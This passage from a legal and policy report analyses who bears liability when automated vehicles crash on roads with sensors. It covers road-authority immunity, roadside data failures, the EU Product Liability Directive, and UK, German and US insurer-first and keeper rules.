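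Later questions covered whether the Model X had failed the consumer-expectations test and whether Huang had been negligent. The last page had blanks for the percentages of fault of Caltrans, Tesla and Huang, which had to total 100. The jury never reached them, so it did not divide fault between a carmaker and a road authority.

In California, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as the loss of a father's companionship. Tesla had settled with the family and was no longer a defendant, but Caltrans would still have owed less for every percentage point of fault the jury assigned to Tesla. The family would therefore have wanted Tesla's share to be as small as possible.

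The result on notice depended on whose knowledge of the damage counted and from what date. The highway patrol had known about it for 11 days when Huang died, but the question on the form was about Caltrans, whose workers had found it three days before his death. Caltrans replaced the cushion a day early if the one-week limit for repairs ran from that discovery, but a week late if it ran from the Prius crash.

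A roadside sensor pack like the one proposed for IEA could have reported the collapsed cushion on the night of 12 March. Caltrans would then have had 11 days' notice, and the defence that succeeded at trial would have been much weaker. Better sensing can help a road authority make repairs sooner, but it can also expose the authority to more claims.

### Other claims against road authorities

Other lawsuits over broken crash cushions have had varying results. Timothy Rush died after hitting an allegedly collapsed cushion on Interstate 35, and a Dallas jury heard his widow and children's claim in January 2025 (Siegel, 2025, *Highway ‘Crash Cushion’ Subject Of Texas Wrongful Death Trial*). TxDOT blamed the driver and said it had not heard about the damage in time to repair it. The jury found for the department, according to LexisNexis' *Rush, et al. v. Texas Department of Transportation*. In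 California, *Driver is killed when he crashes into an already collapsed crash cushion* lists a similar case against Caltrans with a figure of $21 million, although alcohol was said to have contributed to the driver's death.

In some crashes between human drivers, juries have assigned Caltrans a share of the fault. Chakraborty's *$2M Verdict in I-10 Truck Crash and Road Safety Dispute* describes a verdict of 6 March 2026 over a truck that merged into Gabriel Gonzalez Olguin's lane on Interstate 10. Olguin said altered and unmarked lanes, without adequate barriers or warnings, had made the road dangerous. Caltrans denied that it controlled the road and raised fourteen defences, including design immunity. The jury found that Caltrans owned the property and had known of the danger for long enough to act. It assigned 65 percent of the fault to the trucking company, 25 percent to Olguin and 10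 percent to Caltrans.

The damages came to $2 million, so Caltrans's 10 percent is $200,000. But California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, which were $388,000 here, or $291,000 after subtracting Olguin's own share. If the trucking company could not pay, Caltrans might owe all of that plus its 10 percent of the $1,612,000 for pain and suffering:

$291,000 + $161,200 = $452,200

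Caltrans could therefore pay more than twice its 10 percent share. In an earlier case over a Redondo Beach intersection with poor visibility, Caltrans's share was 70 percent of a $35 million verdict, according to LexisNexis' *Ekbatani v. Caltrans*. That share came to $24.5 million. Under the Texas cap, the state would have owed one injured person no more than $250,000.

A crash involving a self-driving test vehicle led to a claim against the city of Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, five days before Huang's crash, an Uber vehicle with a human operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue at night. The vehicle's system detected her about six seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving, and the operator was looking down. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks.

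That autumn the two relatives filed a claim against Tempe for $5 million each, according to the Insurance Journal. They argued that a brick pathway across the median was dangerous because it led people to a place where they were not supposed to cross. Signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Around the time of the claim, Tempe replaced the path with landscaping. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage people from making them.

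The city had not responded when the claim became public in 2019, and its outcome is unclear from public reports. Filing a claim is only a required step before suing. Arizona law treats an unanswered claim as denied after 60 days and generally requires any lawsuit to be filed within a year of the injury. The claim is therefore evidence that a family may seek money from the road authority even after settling with the technology company, but not that the authority would have had to pay.

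### What automated vehicles add to a transport department's exposure

Stoeltje and colleagues studied the question from a transport department's perspective in a project for TxDOT that ended in July 2023. They reviewed 45 documents, interviewed 14 people working in the field, and applied Texas and federal law to seven scenarios that worried the department.

They expected liability for physical defects to stay much the same, because a dangerous road creates an unreasonable risk for passengers of automated and ordinary vehicles alike. The same goes for signs, signals and lane markings. However, the law was untested or silent on electronic data, which does not fit easily within the Texas waiver because the waiver refers to tangible property. It was also untested or silent on whether the department could be liable for a product-related injury, which would matter if it supplied equipment that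 cars relied on, and on a possible conflict between federal vehicle standards and recent Texas law.

The conclusion about physical defects seems right about the legal rules, but the number of claims could still change. A human driver may steer around a worn marking without noticing it, but a car's software may record every one. It may then send the records to the car's manufacturer, or to the road authority if the two share data. After a crash, an injured person's lawyer could ask for those records to prove that the road authority had notice of the defect.

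The study's recommendations include changing Texas statutes to preserve or strengthen the department's immunity, and clarifying how the law protects confidential information from partnerships with companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Implement Operational Strategies to Mitigate CAV Liability Risks by Managing Data* (2024) summarises the operational measures:

- Contracts should require insurance that covers specific automated functions as well as the operator.
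- Specialised adjudicators should settle disputes under those contracts.
- A data management framework should protect personal information and trade secrets.

TxDOT co-sponsored the research, and these measures mainly protect the department. The insurance requirement could also help an injured person, because it would cover claims that a company might otherwise be unable to pay. Stronger immunity would do the opposite by shifting part of the cost from the department to the injured person or the manufacturer, and it would not make a worn marking any less dangerous.

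### A share that the victim cannot collect

Suppose the man in the stalled van lost $5 million, and a jury again put 50 percent of the fault on the manufacturer, 30 percent on the roadside company and 20 percent on the road authority. The authority's share is $1 million. The amount he receives depends on any limit on the authority's liability and on how the law treats unpaid shares. The table assumes both companies can pay.

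| What the road authority pays | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability | Unpaid part of the authority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full share | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $250,000, because of a cap | $4.25 million | $5 million | $750,000 |
| Nothing, because of immunity | $4 million | $5 million | $1 million |

The loss in the last column falls on the victim under several liability and on the companies under joint and several liability. In Texas, a defendant more than 50 percent responsible is jointly and severally liable, and others generally pay only their own shares. If the jury put 51 percent of the fault on the manufacturer instead of 50, the manufacturer could owe the whole $5 million instead of $2.5 million.

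IEA would make this problem more common if a public body ran the roadside packs. In the 2018 worked example, situational awareness accounts for about a fifth of the blame across all accidents. With a self-contained car, the manufacturer is liable for that fifth, and the victim can sue for it in the ordinary way. If a public operator in Texas took over perception, it could raise an immunity defence to that part of the claim, and a $250,000 cap would apply.

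A private operator, as in Gopalswamy's later business model, would avoid most of this. But Texas protects contractors who build or repair highways for the state's transportation department if they followed the contract. A company that installed roadside sensors for the department might claim the same protection. To keep IEA from leaving victims worse off, a legislature would have to waive immunity for roadside equipment, raise the cap, or require the operator to insure against the equipment's failures.

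## When the road sends wrong, late or no data

Roadside data is harder to check than a worn marking or a broken barrier, which a driver can see. A message can be false, late or missing, but the car can also fail to act on a correct one, so the car's response matters as much as the message.

### Four failures and who could have prevented them

| Failure | Roadside operator could | Network provider could | Vehicle developer could |
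|---|---|---|---|
| False message | Test detection in rain and darkness; compare neighbouring sensors | Protect messages from tampering | Check the message against the car's own sensors |
| Late message | Process data faster; timestamp every reading | Give safety messages priority; guarantee a maximum delay | Discard stale data; slow down as delays grow |
| Missing message | Send a regular signal that the equipment is working; install backup power | Provide a second link; report gaps in coverage | Treat silence as a fault and slow down or stop |
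| Correct message ignored | Keep false alarms rare; use a standard format | Very little | Act on the warning unless there is better evidence against it |

The roadside operator is the obvious defendant when a message is false, and a negligence claim would depend on how well the operator had tested and maintained the sensor. The manufacturer would probably face a claim too.

A car at 100 km/h travels about 14 m during a half-second delay in a message. Responsibility for the delay depends on where it arose. Timestamps for the sensor's reading, the sending of the message and its arrival would show whether the road operator or the network was slow. They would also be evidence against the developer, since a car that can read a timestamp can tell that a message is old. The law firm CMS, in *Autonomous vehicles under pressure* (2026), expects that road authorities, or companies that run roads under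 concession, may be responsible when faulty sensors or poorly maintained digital networks cause accidents.

When messages from the road go missing, liability for a crash falls mostly on the vehicle developer. Radio links fail often enough that any developer should plan for failures, as the depot and car-park systems do by stopping the vehicle. The road operator has a weaker defence if it knew that a sensor was dead and told nobody.

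Whether a failure counts as false or missing data can depend on the message format. If a roadside pack sends only hazard warnings, it sends nothing when it fails to detect a van, and the car can't tell this from an empty road. If the pack reports the state of the lane ten times a second, it sends a false report when it fails to detect a van, and a broken link leaves a gap that the car can detect. The second format is safer, but it leaves a record that the operator told cars an occupied lane was empty.

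When a car ignores a correct warning, the developer is likely to bear most of the liability. The developer's best defence would be that the roadside feed had raised too many false alarms to be trusted.

### When roadside data and the car's sensors disagree

Suppose the roadside pack reports a stalled vehicle but the car's radar detects nothing. In this invented example, one stretch of lane in 10,000 contains a stalled vehicle. The pack detects 99 percent of them and raises a false alarm on one empty stretch in 1,000. The radar misses 20 percent of stalled vehicles at this distance and almost never reports one that isn't there. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the lane is blocked are:

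(1 ÷ 10,000) × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) × (0.2 ÷ 1) ≈ 0.02

The warning is therefore wrong about 98 times in 100. Slowing down is still worthwhile if hitting a stalled vehicle is more than about 50 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, which it surely is. Emergency braking is harder to justify, because braking hard for a false alarm could cause a rear-end crash.

If the operator reduced false alarms to one in 100,000, the same warning would be right about two times in three, and a developer that ignored it would have little excuse. The operator's record on false alarms therefore affects the developer's liability for ignoring a true alarm. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors fail independently, which may not be true in fog or heavy rain.

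The reverse disagreement is easier to resolve. If the car's radar detects a van but the roadside system reports an empty lane, the car should normally brake. A developer that let a roadside message cancel the braking would struggle to defend that choice under the risk-utility test, because the alternative design requires only a simple software change.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stalled at intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

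Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had passed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it had designed these checks for an earlier, smaller stage of deployment. It said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

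The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services, said it was looking into the incident. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was discussing emergency response with Waymo and other companies, and preparing rules for remote drivers.

Waymo's account describes a shortage of remote help more than a failure of perception. A blackout affects every car in the area at once, so a backup that can handle occasional requests can fail when many cars need help together. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 cars after half an hour. The last car in the queue will then wait 15 minutes for an answer.

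California law requires drivers to stop at dead signals and proceed when it is safe, so a self-driving car on public roads must be able to do the same. The utility's failure caused the signals to go out, but it would be a poor defence for a company whose cars then blocked an ambulance. The problem would be harder in an IEA corridor, because without backup power its sensor packs would also shut down, and the cars might have no other way to perceive their surroundings.

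### Whether data counts as a product

Strict product liability would help a person injured by a bad roadside message only if the message, or the system that produced it, counts as a product. A US federal appeals court faced a similar question about aircraft charts in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). It held the publisher of a defective approach chart strictly liable, even though the government had supplied the underlying information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after two readers who had relied on it needed liver transplants. It said charts were different because they are technical tools, more like a compass than a book.

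A live report of a van's position is more like the chart than the book, because a machine uses it directly to steer and brake. Brocklesby also suggests that a company could be liable for passing on a road authority's bad data. But neither case involved a continuous digital service, so a court could decide otherwise.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, has more detailed rules. They treat the parts of a roadside feed differently:

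| Part of the feed | Status under the directive |
|---|---|
| Cameras, LiDAR and roadside computers | Products, even when attached to a building |
| Software that detects vehicles | A product, including when it runs in the cloud |
| The content of a report, such as "lane empty" | Information, which is not a product |
| Continuous supply of reports to the car | Possibly a related service, which can be a component of the car |
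| Internet access | Not a related service |

A related service is a digital service whose absence would prevent the product from performing one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A roadside feed to an IEA car would clearly qualify, because the car cannot drive itself without one. It is less clear whether a feed to a car with full on-board perception would qualify, because it may only improve something the car can already do.

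### The manufacturer's control

A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective component, including a related service, if it integrated the component into the car, connected it to the car, or consented to someone else doing so. The directive calls this the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a service.

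If a carmaker signs an agreement with a corridor operator and its cars then use the operator's feed, the feed is within the carmaker's control. If the car has a standard radio that accepts messages from any roadside unit, the feed is probably outside the carmaker's control. A carmaker that keeps a list of approved senders falls between these two cases. Approving a sender looks like consenting to the use of its feed, but a court might compare the list to a recommendation of brands.

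For a feed outside the manufacturer's control, an injured person has three options:

- If the roadside hardware or software was defective, its maker may be liable, because each is a product in its own right.
- If a worker entered the wrong lane closure into a system that worked properly, the error lies in the information, and the claim would have to rest on negligence or another national rule.
- The car itself may be defective. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, and a car that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective even though the connection is not a component.

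It is somewhat unclear whether the directive makes the roadside operator liable. Its definition of an "economic operator" includes the provider of a related service, but its list of liable parties mentions the manufacturer of a defective component and not service providers. Legislators probably meant to include them, since a related service counts as a component. An operator that develops a sensor system for its own use can also be a manufacturer, and public funding alone does not exempt the system. National law cannot cap liability under the directive, so a public operator covered by it could not rely on a limit like the one in Texas.

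These rules undercut IEA's aim of keeping the carmaker responsible only for drive-by-wire. If the carmaker authorises the roadside feed and the decision device, or presents them as part of the car, it is liable to the injured person for defects in both. It could avoid this liability by offering only an open interface, but then it could hardly advertise the car as self-driving in the corridor.

### Several liable parties, and easier proof

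The directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when they are responsible for the same damage, and leaves the details of how they recover money from one another to national law. A third party's contribution, such as a road authority's neglected sign, does not reduce what the companies owe the victim. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award.

There are limits on what the victim can recover. If the van were used only for work, the driver's injuries would be covered but damage to the van would not.

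The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

1. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence it holds. A court can require an understandable presentation instead of raw files.
2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Lacking a legally required data recorder counts as breaking such a rule.
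3. If the defect typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes the causal link.
4. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions, so they don't go as far as reversing the burden of proof, which CMS suggests could help victims. They would still help the man in the van, who could not be expected to explain why a neural network discarded a radar echo. A component maker has its own defence if the car's design or the carmaker's instructions caused the problem. A roadside operator that delivered data within an agreed 300 milliseconds could use this defence against a carmaker whose software needed the data within 100 milliseconds.

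### When the directive applies, and where

The directive covers products first marketed or put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only those after 9 December, and the old 1985 directive covered only products marketed before that day, so neither would have covered a car first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) removed the gap. Older cars stay under the 1985 rules unless a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes them legally new products.

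Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the following:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Complete | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
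| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The German parliament passed its new product liability law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline the government had still not put a bill before parliament.

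An EU directive does not ordinarily bind private companies until national law implements it. If a state is late in doing so, injured people might be able to invoke the directive against a public roadside operator, since a state cannot benefit from its own delay, while the carmaker remained under the old rules. National versions also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and that Finland will not let manufacturers argue that science could not have revealed the defect.

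### Digital traffic orders in the UK

Roads also have legal rules, which a car's sensors cannot always detect. In Britain, councils and other traffic authorities set many speed limits, turning bans and closures through traffic regulation orders. Section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government make regulations requiring authorities to supply digital information about these orders for self-driving cars to use.

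Suppose a council lowers the limit outside a school from 30 to 20 mph, but the digital record still shows 30. A self-driving car follows the record and hits a child. The section sets no special compensation rule for such errors, so ordinary law applies. Under the UK's wider scheme for self-driving vehicles, the insurer would normally pay the child first and could then seek reimbursement from someone else.

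The council might be hard to hold liable. English law rarely makes a public body liable for failing to protect people, but it may do so when the body has made matters worse. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), officers put up a warning sign near an icy stretch of road and took it away when they left. A driver died in a collision there soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police owed him no duty because they had not made the road more dangerous than it was before they arrived.

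By that reasoning, an order missing from the database would probably not make the council liable, just as the missing painted warning did not in *Gorringe*. The claim would be stronger if a false entry led a car to speed up. The outdated limit outside the school could be argued either way. The council might also blame a map company that had failed to load its update, and the parties would ask why the car had not read the 20 mph sign. A cautious developer would have the car obey the lower limit whenever the database and the sign disagree.

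Product liability law adds little certainty here. Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so courts there could treat the same faulty map software differently from courts in Great Britain.

### Who holds the evidence

Investigators need records from both ends of the link to tell the four failures apart. The car should log each message it receives, including the sender and the times it was sent and received, along with its own sensor readings and how its software resolved any conflict. The roadside operator should keep the messages it sent, the underlying sensor data and the equipment's repair history. The network provider's records of delays and outages can then show what happened to the messages in transit.

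The injured person usually has none of this data. The EU's disclosure rule applies to defendants, while national law decides what third parties must produce. Someone who sued only the carmaker might therefore struggle to get the roadside operator's logs. A court also cannot order disclosure of data that no longer exists. If a server overwrites its sensor data every ten seconds, as the depot server may, its operator could avoid the presumption of a defect unless some law required the operator to keep the data.

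Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, found no EU-wide requirement for an event recorder designed to settle liability. Germany goes further than most countries, as its Road Traffic Act requires cars to record changes between human and automated control. Level 4 vehicles must also record network delay and information sent to them from outside. Roussou and colleagues propose quick access to a minimum set of evidence for every crash, including whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, whether it had asked a person to take over and whether its sensors were working properly. They don't list roadside messages, which would have to be added for connected roads.

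### What a blockchain would add

*A Blockchain Based Liability Attribution Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Oham, Kanhere and colleagues, 2018) proposes a shared record that no single company could secretly rewrite. Each block of data contains a hash, a short code calculated from the previous block. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so the other holders of the record can detect the change.

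The record has two sections, each open only to invited members. The operational section is for the car, its manufacturer, service technicians and insurers. It stores crash data, maintenance reports and instructions to install updates. The manufacturer and the car both sign these instructions, so an owner could hardly deny receiving a safety update. In the decision section, insurers and manufacturers submit evidence about disputed crashes, and the government transport authority, police and courts validate it. If a manufacturer altered a car's crash data before submitting it, the hash would no longer match the insurer's copy.

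The chain protects recorded evidence but cannot show that the original reading was true. Oham and colleagues would compare a suspect car's account with those of other vehicles at the same place and time. But there may be no other vehicles nearby, and several cars could share the same error if they all relied on one faulty roadside feed. The chain also holds only a hash of the video, so if someone deletes the video, the hash proves that a file existed but not what it showed.

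The roadside is the weakest part of Oham and colleagues' design. They assume that the transport authority runs the roadside equipment, but the authority also validates evidence and helps to settle disputes, so it could judge a crash that its own sensor had caused. Roadside units pass on witness accounts, but the design has no entry for the messages they send to cars to guide them. The double signature used for updates could also cover these messages. A car receiving ten messages a second gets 36,000 an hour, so the operator and car would probably sign one hash for each minute of messages instead of signing every message.

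Oham and colleagues left implementing and testing their system to future work. The system also has no formula for dividing blame once everyone accepts the evidence. A conventional archive of signed and timestamped copies, run by an independent body, might serve much of the same purpose more simply.

### Contracts about data quality

Companies can settle some of these questions in advance. An accuracy guarantee might specify the share of stalled vehicles the roadside equipment must detect, the false-alarm rate, the maximum position error and the longest acceptable delay. A promise that 95 percent of messages will arrive within 100 milliseconds still allows an average of one late message every two seconds if ten are sent each second. Availability of 99.9 percent allows almost nine hours without service a year, and those hours could all fall during one snowstorm.

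The operator might instead use a disclaimer, supplying data "as is" and requiring the car to verify everything. This warns the developer not to depend on the feed and may defeat the developer's claim against the operator. But under the EU directive, no contract can limit a company's liability to an injured person.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party's losses. If the roadside operator indemnifies the manufacturer for false messages up to $1 million and the manufacturer pays $5 million over a crash, the manufacturer bears the remaining $4 million unless it has another claim. The operator might also be unable to pay what it promised, so the manufacturer would want it to carry insurance. The directive expressly allows a small software company to agree with a manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it. A start-up supplying IEA's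 decision device could qualify, and such an agreement would leave the manufacturer with the cost of the device's bad decisions.

In Europe, a detailed contract that secures good data and a right to reimbursement is also strong evidence that the carmaker consented to the feed, and that consent makes it liable to victims when the feed is defective. A carmaker that accepts open roadside data without an agreement might avoid that liability, but it would have no guarantee of the data's quality and could still face a claim that its car relied too heavily on the data.

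## Making one party pay first and letting it recover from the others

A contract can divide losses between a carmaker and a roadside operator, but it doesn't help an injured person who has to work out which of them failed. The main alternative to splitting liability by component is a law that makes one party pay the victim in full and then lets it recover money from the others.

### One crash under both schemes

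Suppose again that the man in the stalled van lost $5 million, and that the manufacturer was 50 percent to blame, the roadside company 30 percent and the road authority 20 percent.

If each party owes only its own share, the man has to win three claims, and each defendant gains by blaming the other two. He needs an expert to explain why the radar software discarded the echo, another to show that the roadside company maintained its sensor badly, and records showing that the road authority knew about the dead sign.

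If the car's insurer has to pay first, as in Britain, the man needs to prove his losses and that the car, while driving itself, at least partly caused the crash. The insurer may dispute either point, but it can't make him wait while the companies argue about shares. That wait can be long. Walter Huang's family settled with Tesla six years after the Mountain View crash and lost their case against the state the following month. (An insurer-first rule for self-driving vehicles would not have covered Huang, who was using driver assistance.)

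The schemes also differ when a party cannot or need not pay. In this table, the insurer can recover from each party only that party's share.

| Situation | Victim collects if liability is split | Victim collects if the insurer pays first | Insurer's unrecovered cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| Road authority is immune | $4 million | $5 million | $1 million |
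| Road authority is immune and roadside company is bankrupt | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |

The insurer can spread its loss over many customers, while the victim would have to bear it alone. If the insurer covers 100,000 self-driving cars, a $2.5 million loss comes to $25 per car.

Under joint and several liability, the victim would receive the same payments if the manufacturer could pay, but would first have to prove that the manufacturer was liable.

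### Britain: the insurer pays and the authorised entity answers for the driving

Since April 2021, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* has made the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road in Great Britain. Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* explains that Parliament wanted to fill a gap in insurance cover, because ordinary claims depend on a driver's liability and a self-driving car may not have a driver. The government had considered having injured people claim from their own insurers, but rejected this as too disruptive and costly at that stage.

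The statute also covers accidents that the car only partly caused. This matters on an equipped road, where the car's insurer might argue that the car responded correctly to a false report from the roadside. The statute uses the word "caused", and a car that drives into a stationary van has caused the collision in the ordinary sense even if its data were wrong. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* instead says the claimant must prove that the vehicle was "at fault", which would leave room for the insurer's argument.

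A car controlled by roadside computers would probably qualify too. The Act treats a vehicle as driving itself if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it, and a computer is not an individual. A car that a person was steering by remote control would not qualify.

The insurer has limited grounds for paying less:

- If the van driver was partly to blame, perhaps because he left his hazard lights off, his compensation falls by his own share.
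- The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person carelessly letting it drive itself when this was inappropriate.
- If the policyholder knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, the policy may exclude the policyholder's own injuries. The insurer must still pay the man in the van, but may be able to recover the money from the policyholder.
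- The compulsory cover does not include damage to the self-driving car itself, and there is a limit on payments for other property.

The right to payment also depends on an official classification. Goudkamp points out that a car that can clearly drive itself falls outside the 2018 scheme until the government lists it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with formal authorisation.

Once the amount owed to the victim is settled, the insurer can claim from anyone else who is liable to the victim for the accident. That person has the same liability to the insurer as to the victim. The Act does not mention road authorities or roadside operators, but the words "any other person" are wide enough to include them.

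The insurer's right to recover is limited because its claim can be no better than the victim's. If English law gives the victim no claim against the road authority for a missing warning sign, the insurer has no claim either. The same applies if the authority proves that it inspected and repaired the road with reasonable care. To recover from the manufacturer, the insurer still has to prove a defect or carelessness, so the rule moves the expense of that proof from the victim to the insurer.

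On the wording of the Act, an insurer that can prove the manufacturer liable could recover its entire payment from the manufacturer, because English law ordinarily makes each wrongdoer responsible for the whole of an indivisible injury. The manufacturer could then seek contributions from the roadside company and the road authority under the general law, but would bear their shares if they could not pay. An insurer-first rule therefore determines who pays the victim but leaves the allocation of unpaid shares to other law.

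The insurer normally has two years from the settlement to start its recourse claim. The settlement might come years after the crash, and by then the roadside operator may have deleted its sensor records. Goudkamp notes that the 2018 Act has no provision for preserving even the vehicle's own data. An insurer would have to ask for roadside records soon after the crash, long before it knew how much it had to pay.

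The 2024 Act adds a separate kind of responsibility. It implements a four-year review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes*, 2024). Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, this entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives when the self-driving feature is on, but the insurer bears primary civil liability. The person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for the driving until the car issues a valid request to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out.

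The authorised entity answers mainly to the regulator, which can impose penalties or suspend the authorisation. It doesn't automatically have to reimburse the insurer. If a self-driving car runs a red light because of a false message from the roadside, the regulator would take the matter up with the authorised entity, and the insurer could try to recover compensation for any injuries from the roadside operator.

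The requirement for one responsible entity fits IEA poorly. The company supplying the driving decisions would be a natural candidate, but it would have to take responsibility for driving that depended on another company's sensors. It would probably insist on testing the roadside sensor packs or having the right to shut down the corridor.

Britain has not finished putting the 2024 Act into effect. The part on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* forecasts further regulations during 2026 and 2027.

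### Germany: the keeper pays, and a supervisor stands by

Germany applies its long-standing rule on vehicle liability to self-driving vehicles. Section 7 of its Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries and damage arising from the vehicle's operation, whether or not anyone was careless. The keeper is broadly the person or company that uses the vehicle for its own purposes and pays its running costs. For a robotaxi, this would usually be the fleet operator. The keeper must have insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

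The keeper can escape liability if the crash was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. A failed roadside sensor would hardly qualify, because equipment failure is an ordinary risk of using a road with sensors. If the man in the van was also its keeper, a court could weigh the risk from his stalled vehicle against the risk from the self-driving car and reduce his compensation.

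For injuries, the keeper's strict liability is normally limited to €5 million per accident, or €10 million when automated driving caused the harm. A victim who can prove carelessness may claim more.

The law on Level 4 driving also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road constantly and is liable only for carelessness. If a robotaxi stopped because it could not interpret a dead traffic signal, and the supervisor carelessly approved a dangerous manoeuvre, the victim could claim against both the keeper and the supervisor. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

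The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle's electronics from attack, and show that the radio link is secure enough for autonomous driving. The last duty conflicts with IEA's aim of limiting the manufacturer to drive-by-wire, because the link is one of the parts IEA would give to someone else.

German law has no special liability for roadside operators. After paying the victim, the keeper's insurer could claim against the operator for negligence, or under product liability law if the equipment was defective. It could also claim against a road authority that had breached its duty to keep the road safe. These claims are much harder than the victim's easy claim against the keeper.

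### The United States: state liability law and a stalled federal bill

No general American rule makes one company pay first when a self-driving vehicle causes a crash, so the victim has to rely on ordinary state law. Some states instead require the companies to carry more insurance. Greenberg Traurig puts the requirement for driverless testing in California, Nevada and Arizona at over $5 million. This insurance makes it more likely that a liable company can pay, but the victim still has to prove the claim.

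California's 2026 notices of noncompliance go to the car's manufacturer or operator, even if the car made an illegal turn because roadside equipment sent it an outdated map. The law has no equivalent notice for whoever supplied the map. The law also requires two-way voice equipment, an emergency hotline and the ability to move vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official request. These duties don't compensate anyone, though they could matter more than a notice after a blackout like the one in San Francisco.

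The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, the leading federal bill on self-driving cars, would not change this. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their automated driving system is safe. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced the bill on 5 February. The subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 on party lines, although a Democrat, Debbie Dingell, had co-written an earlier draft, according to Smart Cities Dive.

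The bill as introduced created no liability regime. The substitute that Bilirakis (2026) offered in subcommittee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, explicitly provided that complying with its safety-case and reporting rules would not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. States could not ban the sale of a vehicle with a completed safety case, but they would keep their traffic and insurance laws, so a state could still require one party to insure against every crash.

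The bill does not deal well with driving that depends on the road. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, including monitoring the surroundings. In an IEA corridor, that would include the roadside packs, but the bill does not specify which of the three companies would have to prepare the safety case. A new national crash database would record the location, injuries and whether the car was outside its approved operating conditions. The required information does not include messages the car received from the road, so the database would be of little help in a recourse claim against a roadside operator.

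The bill then stalled. On 21 May 2026 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, according to its press release *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026), but that bill had no major provisions on self-driving vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported in June that the committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act. The committee's leaders still hoped to attach the Act to a large transport funding package.

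The main bill in that package, the BUILD America 250 Act, had cleared the transportation committee on 22 May by 62 votes to 2. It includes a framework for self-driving trucks and buses that covers safety cases, crash reports and remote drivers but does not specify who should pay victims. The full House had not approved the bill, contrary to the headline of Peters and colleagues' article.

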